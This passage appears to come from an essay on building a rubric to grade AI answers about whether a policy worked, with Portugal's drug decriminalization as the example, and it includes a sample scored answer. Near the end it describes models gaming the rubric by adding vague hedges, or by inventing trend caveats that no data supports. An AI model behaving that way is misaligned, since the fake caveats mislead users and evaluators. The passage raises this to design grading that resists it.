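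A model could do much of the grading if people checked a sample. Du and colleagues gave GPT-4o a detailed rubric with full, partial and no credit, then had three statistics students grade 150 of the same answers. The scores differed by an average of 11% of the maximum. A similar error here would be almost 2 points out of 16, so a one-point difference between two answers would mean very little. Averages over many answers would be more reliable, unless the grader consistently favored one model's style.

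### Short answers and empty hedging

A short answer can't cover every adopter, and many users don't want a long one. But the repaired answer scored 13 in fewer than 200 words, and even a very short answer can avoid the worst errors:

> Nobody knows yet whether decriminalizing drug possession saves lives. Portugal's drug deaths fell after it did so, but they were already falling, and the country expanded treatment at the same time.

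This answer would score 7, with two points each for the policy description, the earlier trend and the strength of the conclusion, and one for simultaneous changes. It is slightly shorter than the original answer, which scored 0, and it avoids all three disqualifying errors. To compare models fairly, researchers should give them all the same word limit. They could also ask each model what it had left out and score that reply separately, since a user who doesn't ask won't see it.

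A scheme that rewards caution could encourage models to add vague warnings to every answer. Suppose the invented answer ended with "However, every country is different, other factors may have played a role, and more research is needed." The answer would still score 0 for transfer and for simultaneous changes, because it names no specific condition or event. It might gain one point for a slightly weaker conclusion.

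A model trained to score well might also learn to add a specific-sounding caveat about earlier trends to every answer, whether or not it had any data. Graders therefore need to check each stated trend against the reference list, and a false one should score 0.

The test set should include policies with strong evidence behind them as well as policies that had no effect, so that a model that always hedges or always claims an effect will fail some of the questions. If randomized trials in several countries found similar benefits, an answer that called the evidence "mixed" would get 0 for the strength of its conclusion.
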